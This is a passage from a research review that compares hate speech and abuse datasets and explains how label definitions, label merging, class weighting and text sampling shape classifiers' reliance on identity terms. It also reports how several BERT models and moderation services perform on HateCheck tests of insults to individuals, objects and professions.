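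The "group" label combines protected groups with others. It covers insults against people who share an ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation, religion, political affiliation or "other common characteristic", so insults against immigrants, artists and party supporters all receive it. Zampieri and colleagues observe that many of these insults match what people commonly call hate speech, but the labels don't show which ones.

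OLID counts any profanity as offensive, even when it targets nobody, as in a tweet whose writer swears while celebrating the end of a terrible experience. Caselli and colleagues relabelled the same tweets under a narrower definition and called the result AbusEval. They define abusive language as hurtful language that insults or offends another person or group because of their personal qualities, appearance, social status, opinions, statements or actions. This still covers abuse of artists, but it excludes swearing at nothing in particular, abuse that the writer only quotes, and tweets whose meaning is unclear without the surrounding conversation. For example, a tweet that uses a rude word to tell a friend that the writer misses them is offensive in OLID but not abusive in AbusEval.

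Caselli and colleagues judged 2,749 of the 4,400 offensive tweets in OLID's training set abusive and 1,651 not, which removed more than a third of the positive examples. Only 330 of the rejected tweets were untargeted swearing. OLID's annotators had marked the other 1,321 as targeted. Caselli and colleagues also labelled 194 tweets abusive that OLID lists as untargeted, although they hold that abuse always has a target. They relabelled only tweets already marked offensive, so they could not add any abuse that OLID's annotators had overlooked among the remaining 8,840.

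The table shows where the artists sentence would go under each set of guidelines.

| Dataset | Size | Class that a detector is meant to find | "Artists are parasites to our society" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 16,914 tweets | Sexist (20%) or racist (12%) | Neither |
| Davidson and colleagues | 24,783 tweets | Hateful (5.8%) | Probably offensive |
| Founta and colleagues | 99,996 tweets | Hateful (5.0%) | Probably abusive |
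| HatEval | 13,000 tweets | Hateful to women or migrants (42%) | Not hateful |
| Contextual Abuse Dataset | About 25,000 Reddit entries | Several | Affiliation-directed abuse |
| Wikipedia toxicity | 159,686 comments | Toxic (9.6%) | Toxic |
| OLID | 14,100 tweets | Offensive (33%) | Offensive, aimed at a group |
| AbusEval | The same 14,100 tweets | Abusive (21%) | Abusive |

### What happens when researchers merge the labels

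A dataset with a separate class for other abuse preserves the distinction only if researchers use all its labels. Röttger and colleagues merged labels in both Twitter datasets, so sentences like "You make me sick" and "The bus was late again" have the same label.

In Davidson's data, the merged non-hateful class has 23,353 tweets, and 82% of them come from the offensive class, so a model trained on this data mostly learns to tell hate speech from other rude language. In Founta's data, the non-hateful class has 95,031 tweets, of which 29% are abusive and the rest are normal or spam, so a model trained on it mostly learns to tell hate speech from ordinary tweets. Both models are trained not to flag insults to individuals, but the proportions differ so much that one can't assume they will treat such insults alike.

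Merging also leaves very few positive examples, and researchers commonly compensate by weighting the classes. The usual training penalty for each text, cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotators' label, so it grows as that probability shrinks. If a model gives a tweet a 20% chance of being hateful, the penalty is −ln 0.2, or 1.61, if annotators labelled it hateful, and −ln 0.8, or 0.22, if they labelled it non-hateful. But non-hateful tweets outnumber hateful ones by more than 16 to 1 in Davidson's data, so a model can keep its total penalty low by giving nearly every tweet a low probability of hate.

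Röttger and colleagues therefore multiplied the penalty on hateful tweets by the number of other tweets per hateful tweet, which makes the hateful tweets count for as much in total as all the others. The multiplier is about 16.3 in Davidson's data, which raises the penalty in the example from 1.61 to about 26, and about 19 in Founta's.

Weighting makes a model more likely to call a tweet hateful. Let *q* be the chance that annotators would label a certain kind of tweet hateful, and *w* the multiplier. The average penalty is smallest when the model gives such tweets a hate probability of *wq* ÷ (*wq* + 1 − *q*), which exceeds one half when *q* exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + *w*). For Davidson's data that threshold is 5.8%, the share of hateful tweets in the dataset. An ideally trained model would thus flag any kind of tweet that is more likely to be hateful than the average one. This may well include an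 insult to a profession if its wording resembles hate speech. The merged label has the opposite effect because it presents most insults as negative examples, and only tests on actual insults can show which effect is stronger.

Merging "offensive" with "hateful" to train an abuse detector would instead give 20,620 positive examples in Davidson's data, 83% of the total. The harmless tweets would then need extra weight.

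### Annotators disagree most at the boundary

Davidson and colleagues report an agreement score of 92%, calculated by the crowdsourcing company, but the votes on individual tweets show less agreement. A majority of workers called 5% of the tweets hate speech, while all of them did so for only 1.3%. Only about a quarter of the hate speech labels were therefore unanimous, compared with about 70% of the offensive ones (53% of all tweets out of 76%). For some tweets in the hateful class, a third of the workers chose another label.

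Waseem and Hovy labelled their tweets themselves and had an outside annotator review the labels. Agreement had a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Sexism accounted for 85% of the disagreements, and the reviewer nearly always wanted to change the label to "neither". For example, Waseem and Hovy had marked "There just horrible #lemontarts #MKR" as sexist, and the reviewer had not. In another tweet, someone told a contestant named Kat that other people had fought hard too. Waseem and Hovy thought the tweet singled out a woman, while the reviewer thought it was about effort. These disputes are over whether the speaker attacked someone *for being* a woman, which is the part of the definition that is hardest to judge from a short text.

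In Founta's main labeling round, at least four of the five workers agreed on 55.9% of the tweets. Normal tweets and spam make up most of that dataset, so the figure is a poor measure of how well workers separated abusive tweets from hateful ones. Founta and colleagues say workers still sometimes confused the two. Of the workers, 48% came from Venezuela and about 10% from the United States. They were judging English tweets, and some may have missed which groups an American insult referred to.

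Agreement on whether a text is offensive at all seems higher, though the evidence is thin. OLID's kappa of 0.83 comes from five people labelling just 21 tweets. In the full annotation, the first two workers gave the same answers at all three levels only about 60% of the time. For AbusEval, three researchers on the project labelled 100 tweets as explicitly abusive, implicitly abusive or not abusive. Their kappa was 0.61, and it rose to 0.86 when they discussed their disagreements and labelled the same tweets again. The lower figure is a better guide to how well strangers would agree. Sarcasm about gun control caused some of the disagreement, because it's hard to tell a hostile opinion from an insult to the people who disagree with it.

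Annotators still disagree after training and discussion. In the Contextual Abuse Dataset, the average kappa was 0.583, with 0.513 for person-directed abuse and 0.453 for affiliation-directed abuse. For identity-directed abuse, the paper gives 0.419 in its text and 0.498 in its table. Kappas for different label sets aren't strictly comparable, but none of these suggests that people find the categories easy to apply. Some of the errors that researchers later count against a classifier will be on texts that annotators disagreed about.

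### How much abuse has no protected target?

OLID and the Contextual Abuse Dataset allow a rough count of abuse with no protected target because their annotators recorded the kind of target. AbusEval lacks such labels, but *Annotating Hate Speech Towards Identity Groups* (Parent, Georgiades and colleagues, 2025) adds them for AbusEval's 798 implicitly abusive tweets.

| Dataset | Target | Number | Share |
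|---|---|---|---|
| **OLID** (4,640 offensive tweets) | An individual | 2,507 | 54% |
| | A group of any kind | 1,152 | 25% |
| | An organisation, event or issue | 430 | 9% |
| | None | 551 | 12% |
| **Contextual Abuse Dataset** (5,190 abuse labels) | An identity | 2,712 | 52% |
| | An affiliation | 1,366 | 26% |
| | A person | 1,112 | 21% |
| **AbusEval, implicit abuse** (798 tweets) | An identity group, as Parent and colleagues define it | 395 | 49% |
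| | Other abuse | 393 | 49% |
| | Not abuse after all | 10 | 1% |

In the Contextual Abuse Dataset, 48% of the abuse labels (a comment can have several) concern a person or an affiliation instead of an identity. In OLID, about three quarters of the offensive tweets aren't aimed at a group. Some attacks on individuals will have been about their religion or sex, which lowers the share without a protected target, but many of the groups attacked were political, which raises it.

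Parent and colleagues' even split is the least useful of the three because their "identity groups" include police officers, teachers, political parties and movements. Their examples of identity abuse include "Liberals are so pathetic!", which would not count as hate speech under most lists in the previous section. Even with this broad definition, five annotators reached a kappa of 0.54.

The evidence for Wikipedia is indirect. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko sorted the comments by topic with a program that groups texts by the words they share. Almost half of the toxic comments fell into two general topics, and these were mostly personal insults unrelated to any identity group. Another topic consisted of editors and administrators attacking one another. Training data drawn from these comments therefore includes a lot of ordinary quarrelling.

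All these shares depend on how researchers found the texts. Abuse is rare, between 0.1% and 3% of tweets depending on the label, according to Founta and colleagues. If researchers sampled tweets at random, they would pay annotators to read mostly harmless ones, so they look where they expect abuse. The systematic review lists datasets in which the class researchers wanted makes up anywhere from 6% to 98% of the texts. In one project, Founta and colleagues mixed random tweets with a "boosted" sample of tweets that had strongly negative wording and at least one offensive word. About 4% of the random tweets were abusive or hateful, compared with almost half of the boosted ones.

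The search method also affects which targets appear in a dataset. Zampieri and colleagues searched for phrases such as "he is", "she is" and "you are", which tend to introduce remarks about one person. They also tried "they are" but dropped it because only 5.9% of the tweets it found were offensive. That decision partly explains the large share of individual targets in OLID. Half of the tweets came from political searches, such as "liberals", "conservatives" and "gun control", so much of the group abuse must concern politics.

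The Contextual Abuse Dataset comes from 16 Reddit communities, which Vidgen and colleagues selected from 117 where they expected abuse. They left out communities with a clear political ideology, which probably reduced the amount of abuse aimed at affiliations. They also left out communities that attacked only one group, which probably reduced the amount aimed at identities. It's unclear which effect was larger.

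Davidson and colleagues collected tweets by searching for slurs, so a classifier trained on their dataset almost certainly has few examples of insults to professions to learn from under any label. The artists sentence contains no slur and would have entered their sample only by accident, as some harmless tweets did because Hatebase lists "bird" and "charlie". Waseem and Hovy's search had a similar effect. It also drew all 1,972 racist tweets from only nine users, and most of those tweets were about Islam or Judaism.

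Hate's share of the abuse also depends on how labels are counted. In the 80,000 tweets that Founta and colleagues describe, 11% of the workers' judgments were "abusive" and 7.5% were "hateful", so hate made up about 40% of the two combined. In the larger version, which counts each tweet once by its final label, hate makes up only 15%. A likely reason is that "hateful" votes often lose to "abusive" ones in a majority vote. The larger version may also contain more boosted tweets, which Founta and colleagues planned to add.

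A perfect hate speech detector would catch only the abuse that is hate speech. That is about 52% of the abuse in the Contextual Abuse Dataset, if all identity-directed abuse counts as hate speech. In the larger Founta version, the detector would catch about 15%, though some of the tweets it missed would just be people swearing.

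## Why do classifiers lean on identity terms, and does the label set change that?

Classifiers tend to score a text as more likely to be hateful or abusive when it contains an identity term, a word that names a group, such as "Muslim", "gay" or "women", often even when the text is friendly. Training fits the model's probabilities to the labels without giving it a definition to apply, so any word that occurs more often in texts labeled hateful or abusive than in others becomes evidence for that label. The strength of that evidence depends on what the labels mean and which texts the researchers gathered.

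### A worked example

Suppose a site has 1,000 comments in the same proportions as the 100 in the first section, and that they name protected groups this often:

| | Names a protected group | Names none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hate speech** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Other abuse** | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| **Harmless** | 30 | 670 | 700 |
| **Total** | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The 20 hateful comments without an identity term might use "they" or a code word instead. The ten comments that contain an identity term but are abusive in other ways mention a group in passing, like the complaint about the cauliflower at dinner with two Muslim friends.

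Under hate labels, 80 of the 120 comments with an identity term are positive (67%), compared with 20 of the 880 without one (2.3%), so the term makes a positive label 29 times as likely. Under abuse labels, the figures are 90 of 120 (75%) and 210 of 880 (24%), so the term makes a positive label only about three times as likely. The rate for comments with the term rises from 67% to 75% because all hate speech is also abuse, but the term does much less to separate the two classes.

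The reasons for the link also differ. Under hate labels, a reference to a group is part of the definition, so an identity term is a legitimate but insufficient cue. Even a classifier that recognised hostile wording perfectly would need to identify the target, because 80 of the 90 abusive comments with an identity term are hate speech (89%), compared with 20 of the 210 without one (9.5%). Under abuse labels, the same classifier would not need the identity term, since a hostile comment is abuse whoever it attacks. Real classifiers often misjudge hostility, and they rely on the identity term when the wording is unfamiliar.

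Under abuse labels, the link exists only because people on this invented site mostly mention groups in order to attack them. If the researchers add 270 harmless comments that name a group, perhaps from a mosque's news page, the chance of abuse given an identity term falls to 90/390 = 23%, about the same as without one, so the link disappears. Under hate labels, the chance of hate speech given an identity term falls to 80/390 = 21%, which is still nine times the figure for comments without one.

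### Abuse labels: the Wikipedia comments

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) found such a link in an abuse-trained classifier. The team trained a neural network of an older type than BERT on 127,820 Wikipedia comments that annotators had marked as toxic or not. Early versions gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man." They then counted how often 51 identity terms appeared in toxic comments and in comments overall.

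The counts give a rough estimate of the chance that a comment containing a term is toxic. The estimate is the term's frequency in toxic comments times the share of comments that are toxic (9.6% in the team's test set), divided by the term's frequency in all comments.

| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Implied chance that a comment with the term is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
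| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

The published frequencies are rounded, so the last column is approximate, especially for the rare terms, but the differences are too large to come from rounding alone. Both "gay" and "atheist" name protected groups, yet "gay" was strong evidence of toxicity and "atheist" was no evidence, a difference that the definition of toxicity doesn't explain.

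Dixon and colleagues then added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, much as the worked example adds 270 comments. This was enough to bring each over-represented term's toxic share in line with that of the whole dataset. They also matched the passages by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. For comparison, they trained a second model with 4,620 random article passages. They tested all the models on 77,000 sentences built from templates, such as "I am" or "I hate all" followed by an identity term.

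To measure unequal treatment, the team added up the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. The balanced data reduced this sum by 29%, from 74.1 to 52.9, while the random passages increased it slightly, to 77.7. The model's ability to rank toxic comments above harmless ones on ordinary Wikipedia data barely changed. The labels were the same throughout, so the texts must have caused at least part of the bias. Most of the unevenness remained, however, and may have other causes. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists the make-up of a site's users and annotators' prejudices alongside the choice of texts. Extra harmless passages can't correct the labels of an annotator who is too quick to mark comments about gay people as toxic.

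### How the search for texts creates cues

Identity terms are one case of a more general problem. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) ranked words in several datasets by how much more often they occurred in abusive posts than chance would predict. In Founta's tweets, which came from a largely random sample, the top ten were nearly all swear words and insults. In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, the list included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport", because many of the tweets were sexist remarks about women commenting on football.

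Wiegand and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Waseem and Hovy's dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets containing "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% as abusive, though at most 5% were. They call it an abuse detector, but it counts as hate-trained here because the dataset's only positive labels are racism and sexism. Removing 25 topic words from the data lowered its F1 on the dataset's own tweets from 80.5 to 74.7. A good score on such a dataset therefore partly comes from recognizing its topics.

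The search also affected identity terms. In another dataset, by Warner and Hirschberg, 14.3% of the posts were abusive, but almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts. A classifier could score well on that dataset by flagging the word.

Wiegand and colleagues attribute most of this to the way researchers searched for texts, but they compared datasets from different sites, so the sites could be responsible. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, compared sampling methods within each site. From each of two large collections, one of Wikipedia comments and one from the Civil Comments platform, they drew some samples at random and others by searching for topic words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism". The topic samples contained less abuse than the random ones in the Wikipedia comments (6.2% against 9.5%), but slightly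 more in the Civil Comments collection (9.3% against 8.1%). Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the texts can matter more than the sampling method. Their topic list mixed identity terms with political words, so the result is weak evidence about any one term, but it suggests that a word like "muslim" may signal abuse on one site and not on another.

### Hate labels: Gab and Stormfront

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) looked for the same dependence in classifiers trained on hate speech. They fine-tuned BERT on posts from Gab, which is popular with the far right, and separately on sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. The Gab training set had 2,027 hateful posts out of 24,353, and the Stormfront set had 1,059 hateful sentences out of 7,896.

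The researchers measured a word's importance by blanking it out and recording how far the hate score fell. Because the fall might depend on the surrounding phrase, they repeated the test many times, using a language model to replace the neighbouring words with plausible alternatives, and averaged the results. In the classifier trained on Gab, the 20 most important words included "jews", "mosques", "islam", "muslim" and "mexican" alongside slurs.

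They then ran the classifiers on New York Times articles containing the identity terms, assuming that the newspaper publishes hate speech only in quotations. The Gab classifier wrongly flagged an average of 22% of 12,500 articles over ten training runs. The Stormfront classifier flagged 8% of 5,000. One flagged sentence was about ethnic hatred among Africans.

Röttger and colleagues tested the same weakness with sentences that are clearly not hateful. HateCheck has 126 neutral sentences that name a protected group, such as "I live with two [group name]," and 189 positive ones, such as "I love immigrants." The table shows the share that each system classified correctly. The final column shows the share of all HateCheck's hateful sentences that each system flagged.

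| System | Neutral sentences correct | Positive sentences correct | Hateful sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on Davidson's tweets | 20.6% | 21.7% | 75.5% |
| BERT trained on Founta's tweets | 58.7% | 52.9% | 65.5% |
| Perspective, "identity attack" score | 84.1% | 54.0% | 89.5% |
| SiftNinja, a commercial service | 100% | 100% | 9.0% |

BERT trained on Davidson's tweets flagged 79% of the neutral sentences and 75.5% of the hateful ones, so its output was close to useless for short sentences that name a group. SiftNinja's perfect scores mean little because it flagged hardly anything. Perspective did much worse on praise than on neutral statements, so the group's name can't be its only cue. Perhaps it classifies strong feeling next to a group's name as hate.

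The two BERT models have the same architecture, so their differences must come from their training data. For example, the model trained on Davidson's tweets correctly classified only 35% of the sentences naming women, compared with 69% to 74% for the other six groups. Sexist tweets in Davidson's dataset tended to be labeled offensive, and the offensive class was merged into the non-hateful examples. The word "women" was therefore probably weak evidence of hate in that dataset, or even evidence against it.

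### The same texts with both kinds of label

None of these studies compares hate labels with abuse labels on the same texts. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, do. They trained six BERT classifiers, using hate labels and then abuse labels for each of three datasets: Founta's, Davidson's and the Contextual Abuse Dataset. They also replaced the usual single importance score with two measures:

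- **Necessity** is the probability that the classifier withdraws its flag when the word changes.
- **Sufficiency** is the probability that the classifier flags the text when the word stays and the other words change.

In "I hate women", the word "women" should have high necessity for a hate detector, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech. It should have low sufficiency, because mentioning women isn't hateful.

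To estimate necessity and sufficiency, Balkır and colleagues blanked out random sets of words and had a language model fill the gaps. They fine-tuned the model only on harmless texts so that it wouldn't write new abuse around a group's name. For "These Muslims disgust me so much", the classifier trained on Founta's hate labels gave "Muslims" a sufficiency of 1, so the name alone was enough to get the sentence flagged. The necessity of "disgust" was only 0.2. When the sentence was about women, "disgust" had a necessity of 0.96 and "women" had a sufficiency of 0.3.

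The table gives averages over HateCheck's most explicit hateful sentences. The last column shows how often the classifier flagged harmless sentences naming each group. Each cell lists the value for "women" first, then the value for "Muslims".

| Training data | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate labels | 0.82 / 0.89 | 0.29 / 0.81 | 2% / 78% |
| Founta, abuse labels | 0.54 / 0.65 | 0.34 / 0.82 | 2% / 78% |
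| Davidson, hate labels | 0.58 / 0.91 | 0.21 / 0.74 | 2% / 78% |
| Davidson, abuse labels | 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.43 / 0.41 | 31% / 22% |
| Contextual Abuse, hate labels | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.71 / 0.88 | 36% / 82% |
| Contextual Abuse, abuse labels | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.64 / 0.88 | 42% / 96% |

Abuse labels made the classifiers less dependent on the identity term, lowering its necessity in five of the six comparisons, as the definitions would predict. They did not reliably lower its sufficiency. In Founta's data and the Contextual Abuse Dataset, "Muslims" was as sufficient under abuse labels as under hate labels, and the classifiers flagged at least as many harmless mentions of Muslims as they did under hate labels.

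Davidson's data are the exception, probably because of how the labels are merged. Abuse labels add the large offensive class, which includes many sexist tweets, to the positive class. "Women" then becomes a stronger cue, and false positives on harmless mentions of women rise from 2% to 31%. "Muslims" becomes a weaker cue because hateful tweets are now a small part of the positive class. The figures for harmless mentions come from only 45 sentences per group, and necessity varied considerably between sentences, so small differences in the table mean little.

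Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, also found that abuse labels don't remove the effect. They filled each of 333 HateCheck templates with seven group names and compared the models' scores. Two of the models, HateBERT and ToxDect, were trained on offensive or toxic language in general. Like the others in the study, both gave higher scores to sentences about gay people, black people and Muslims, and lower scores to sentences about women and disabled people. ToxDect, which its developers had trained to reduce such bias, had the largest single distortion, 33.9 points for black people.

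### What this predicts for abuse that names no group

A hate-trained classifier that treats an identity term as necessary should leave "Artists are parasites to our society" unflagged. In the worked example, 190 of the 300 abusive comments are not hateful and contain no identity term, so a classifier that followed this rule would miss at least 63% of the abuse. Consistent with this prediction, Balkır and colleagues found that the classifier with the highest necessity flagged almost no abuse of non-protected targets, while the one with the lowest flagged the most.

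The prediction is less certain for a classifier trained with class weighting. In the worked example, hateful comments would get nine times the weight of other comments, and a hostile comment without an identity term has a 9.5% chance of being hateful. An ideally trained model would therefore score such comments at 49%, just below the usual 50% threshold. With a slightly different mix of comments, it would flag them all.

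Classifiers trained on abuse labels should find more of this abuse because their training data includes positive examples of it. But they may still be worse at finding subtle abuse of artists than subtle abuse of Muslims. When the wording is mild or sarcastic, the name of a frequently attacked group can push the score over the threshold in a way that the word "artists" can't. This is an inference from the high sufficiency scores; none of these studies measured it.

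### Does reducing the reliance help?

The obvious way to reduce false positives is to make the classifier rely less on identity terms. The studies above didn't directly test whether this would also make it flag more abuse of non-protected targets.

The simpler of the two remedies Kennedy and colleagues tried was to delete 25 identity terms from all the texts, in training and in testing. With the Gab data, this cut the share of New York Times articles flagged from 22% to 10%, but recall on hateful Gab posts fell from 67% to 60%. That drop in recall is what one would expect if the terms are a legitimate cue, because deleting them leaves the classifier with the same words for an attack on immigrants as for an attack on nobody in particular.

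The other remedy kept the identity terms but penalised the classifier for relying on them. Kennedy and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for each identity term in the text, equal to the term's squared importance multiplied by a constant, α, that sets the penalty's strength.

| Gab classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | New York Times articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 69.9% | 66.8% | 67.9 | 22% |
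| Terms deleted | 67.6% | 60.1% | 63.4 | 10% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 70.2% | 69.0% | 69.5 | 17% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 64.3% | 69.4% | 66.7 | 10% |

After the penalty, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of important words and "jews" fell 773. Words like "poisoned", "infection", "traitor" and "destroys" rose. People also use these general terms of hostility about politicians, companies and former friends, so the penalised classifier would probably flag more abuse of non-protected targets.

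The precision figures offer some indirect support. In an estimate based on those figures and the size of the test set, the strong penalty raised the number of non-hateful Gab posts that the classifier flagged from about 107 to about 143, out of 1,214. The extra posts could plausibly be ordinary insults, but Kennedy and colleagues don't break the errors down by type. They are unlikely to be harmless mentions of groups, since the strong penalty more than halved the flags on newspaper articles. The weak penalty left the number of flagged posts almost unchanged, so any such effect probably depends on the strength of the penalty.

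Another approach is to change the training data, for example by adding counterfactual pairs, in which a small edit to a text changes its meaning and perhaps its label. Pairing "I hate immigrants" with "I love immigrants" should teach a classifier that the group's name isn't enough for a positive label. But that pair contains no information about artists or cauliflower, so it probably wouldn't change how the classifier treats them. If "I hate immigrants" is paired with "I hate artists" instead, the correct label for the second sentence depends on the task. Under hate labels it is negative, so the pair would teach the classifier to ignore abuse of artists, whereas under abuse labels both sentences are positive, so the pair would teach it to disregard the target. Röttger and colleagues suggest adding training cases that resemble the HateCheck tests a model fails, but warn that this could introduce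 other biases.

Adding harmless mentions of groups, as Dixon and colleagues did, can make a hate-trained classifier with class weighting start to flag ordinary insults, even though the texts that name no group stay the same. In the worked example, the extra 270 comments raise the multiplier from 9 to 11.7. The ideal score for a hostile comment without an identity term then rises from 49% to 55%. Researchers could avoid this by keeping the old multiplier.

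Jin and colleagues corrected the model's scores without changing the model, by subtracting each group's average distortion. For Perspective, this raised recall on hate against women from 62% to 78%, with a small loss of precision. The correction cannot affect abuse that names no group, because there is no group distortion to subtract.

### Newer models and another cue

Recent tests find that commercial moderation services still rely on identity terms. Hartmann and colleagues sent five million queries to five services and found that the services frequently relied on words such as "black" to predict hate. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested detectors on texts written by language models. Of the 595 texts about gay people that Perspective flagged as hate speech, 508 were harmless, including "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight."

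The newest large language models seem to have mostly overcome this problem. Wang and Song tested four of them on HateCheck in September 2026, and all four scored above 95% when the researchers averaged accuracy on hateful and non-hateful sentences. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful sentences about black people and no more than 3.6% for any other group. But eight of its 13 errors on sentences about black people involved reclaimed slurs, words that members of a group use about themselves, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On sentences with identical wording for all seven groups, the gap shrank to 3.6 points. HateCheck's sentences have been public for years, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

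The opposite error, missing hate against some groups, remains. Changing only the group's name reversed Hy4 Preview's classification of 10.5% of the hateful templates, mostly because the model missed hate against women. The figure for MiniMax M3.1 Flash was 0.9%. HateCheck's definition of hate speech lists sex as a protected characteristic, but adding it to the prompt didn't close the gap.

Profanity is a cue unrelated to groups. In *Profanity as a cue* (March 2026), Ye, Song and colleagues tested its effect by asking smaller open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families whether sentences were hate speech. When they added a swear word to the end of harmless sentences, accuracy dropped sharply across the models, and the larger ones lost more. When they masked the swear word in harmless complaints, such as one about a late train, accuracy rose to nearly perfect for many models. Llama Guard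 3, a moderation model, was the most robust. The paper's table of rules for sorting the HateCheck sentences appears to have its rows mixed up. If that is more than a printing error, the results are unreliable.

If the results hold, they complicate the prediction about abuse without identity terms. A model that treats swearing as a sign of hate will flag an insult with swear words aimed at a colleague or a referee, even when its instructions limit it to hate speech. It is more likely to miss "Artists are parasites to our society", which contains neither a swear word nor the name of a protected group.

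## What do hate speech classifiers do with abuse of objects, individuals and professions?

Three tests in HateCheck bear on the prediction that hate speech detectors will miss abuse with no protected target. Their sentences attack objects ("I really can't stand cauliflower"), individuals ("You make me sick") and non-protected groups such as professions ("Artists are parasites to our society"). Röttger and colleagues ran them on two fine-tuned BERT models and two commercial services, and the results only partly match the prediction. One service flagged almost none of the sentences, but one of the BERT models flagged most insults to individuals and professions.

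### How HateCheck works

HateCheck consists of 29 functional tests, a method Röttger and colleagues took from software engineering. Each test checks one specific ability, such as recognising hate phrased as a question. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, and the other 11 contain non-hateful sentences that closely resemble hateful ones, so that a system can't do well by reacting to a few words. For example, "You make me sick" is the hateful template "You [group name] make me sick" without the group name.

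The team chose what to test by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at 16 British, German and American NGOs that deal with online hate. Most had been targets of it themselves. The team asked them what moderation systems get wrong and what an ideal system would do. The most common complaint was that systems flag people who quote hate speech to object to it. From an initial list of 59 abilities, the team kept those it could test with single English sentences and unambiguous labels. It left out humour, for example, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

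The three tests on non-protected targets come from the research literature. The team cites no interviews in support of them, which is unsurprising because the interviewees worked on hate speech, not on school bullying or abuse of shop staff. These tests are meant to catch false positives for hate, but they can also be used to measure how much other abuse a system finds.

HateCheck began with 3,901 sentences, most of them made from templates with a gap for a group's name. Ten trained annotators checked the labels, five per sentence, and agreement was very high (kappa 0.93). The final set excludes the 22 sentences on which fewer than four of the five annotators agreed with the intended label, along with everything from the same templates, leaving 3,728. The annotators judged only whether a sentence was hateful, so HateCheck has no labels for abuse. Treating its attacks on individuals and professions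 as abuse is an assumption, though an easy one to accept for sentences like "I will hurt you."

### The four systems, and what has become of two of them

The two BERT models are the hate-trained classifiers described earlier, one fine-tuned on Davidson's tweets and the other on Founta's. They have similar macro-F1 scores on held-out tweets from their own datasets, 70.8 and 70.3 respectively. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) repeated the training in *Checking HateCheck* and got 69.7 and 71.7, which reverses the order, so these scores give no reason to prefer either model.

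The commercial services were Perspective and SiftNinja, a filter from the Canadian company Two Hat. Röttger and colleagues used Perspective's "identity attack" score, meant to find hostile comments that target people because of their identity, and counted a sentence as flagged if it scored at least 50%. SiftNinja grades hate speech as mild, bad or severe, and they counted all three grades as flags. They tested Perspective in December 2020 and SiftNinja in January 2021.

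Neither test will be repeatable for much longer, if it still is. According to its *Perspective API* page, Jigsaw will close the service after 31 December 2026 because demand for standalone tools of this kind has fallen, and it will not help users move to another service. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw also updated the model repeatedly without version numbers, so the closure leaves published results that nobody can reproduce. The figures below describe Perspective as it was in December 2020.

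In a launch post on Product Hunt's *Sift Ninja* page, a Two Hat employee described SiftNinja as a simple filter for start-ups, gaming sites and media sites, built on the text classifier of the company's larger product, Community Sift. Microsoft (2021) announced in October that year that it had bought Two Hat. It still sells Community Sift, but its product page, *Filter out the negative, build on the positive*, doesn't mention SiftNinja. Customers can adjust Community Sift's rules for their own communities, so SiftNinja's 2021 results are weak evidence of how any site that uses Community Sift now moderates abuse.

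### Results on the three tests

The table gives the share of sentences each system classified correctly. HateCheck labels all of these sentences non-hateful, so "correct" means the system did not flag the sentence.

| Test | Example | Cases | BERT, Davidson's tweets | BERT, Founta's tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **F22: objects** | "I really can't stand cauliflower." | 65 | 87.7% | 84.6% | 95.4% | 100% |
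| **F23: individuals** | "You make me sick." | 65 | 27.7% | 55.4% | 84.6% | 100% |
| **F24: non-protected groups** | "Artists are parasites to our society." | 62 | 35.5% | 59.7% | 62.9% | 98.4% |

Of the 65 insults to individuals, the model trained on Davidson's tweets flagged 47, the one trained on Founta's tweets flagged 29, and Perspective flagged 10. The first two models differ this much even though they have the same architecture and almost the same score on their own test data.

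All four systems did best, or equal best, on objects. The Davidson-trained model flagged only eight of those 65 sentences, although their wording is as hostile as that of the others. It must therefore respond to something besides hostility, most likely the presence of a human target.

Perspective made more errors on professions than on individuals, flagging 23 of 62 sentences about professions and 10 of 65 about individuals. A sentence like "Artists are parasites to our society" has the form of typical hate speech, in which a plural noun names a group and the rest condemns it. Perspective may have learned this form better than it learned which groups count as targets of hate speech. Jigsaw's description of the score also refers to "identity" without listing any identities. If a profession can be an identity, as some artists would say theirs is, some of the 23 flags were not mistakes.

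SiftNinja flagged hardly anything in HateCheck, hateful or not, so its near-perfect results on abuse of objects, individuals and professions mean little. Overall accuracy on HateCheck can also mislead, by favoring models that flag too much. Since 68.8% of the sentences are hateful, a program that flagged everything would score 68.8%, better than either BERT model (63.2% and 60.2%). Perspective scored 76.6%.

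### Is dislike of an object abuse?

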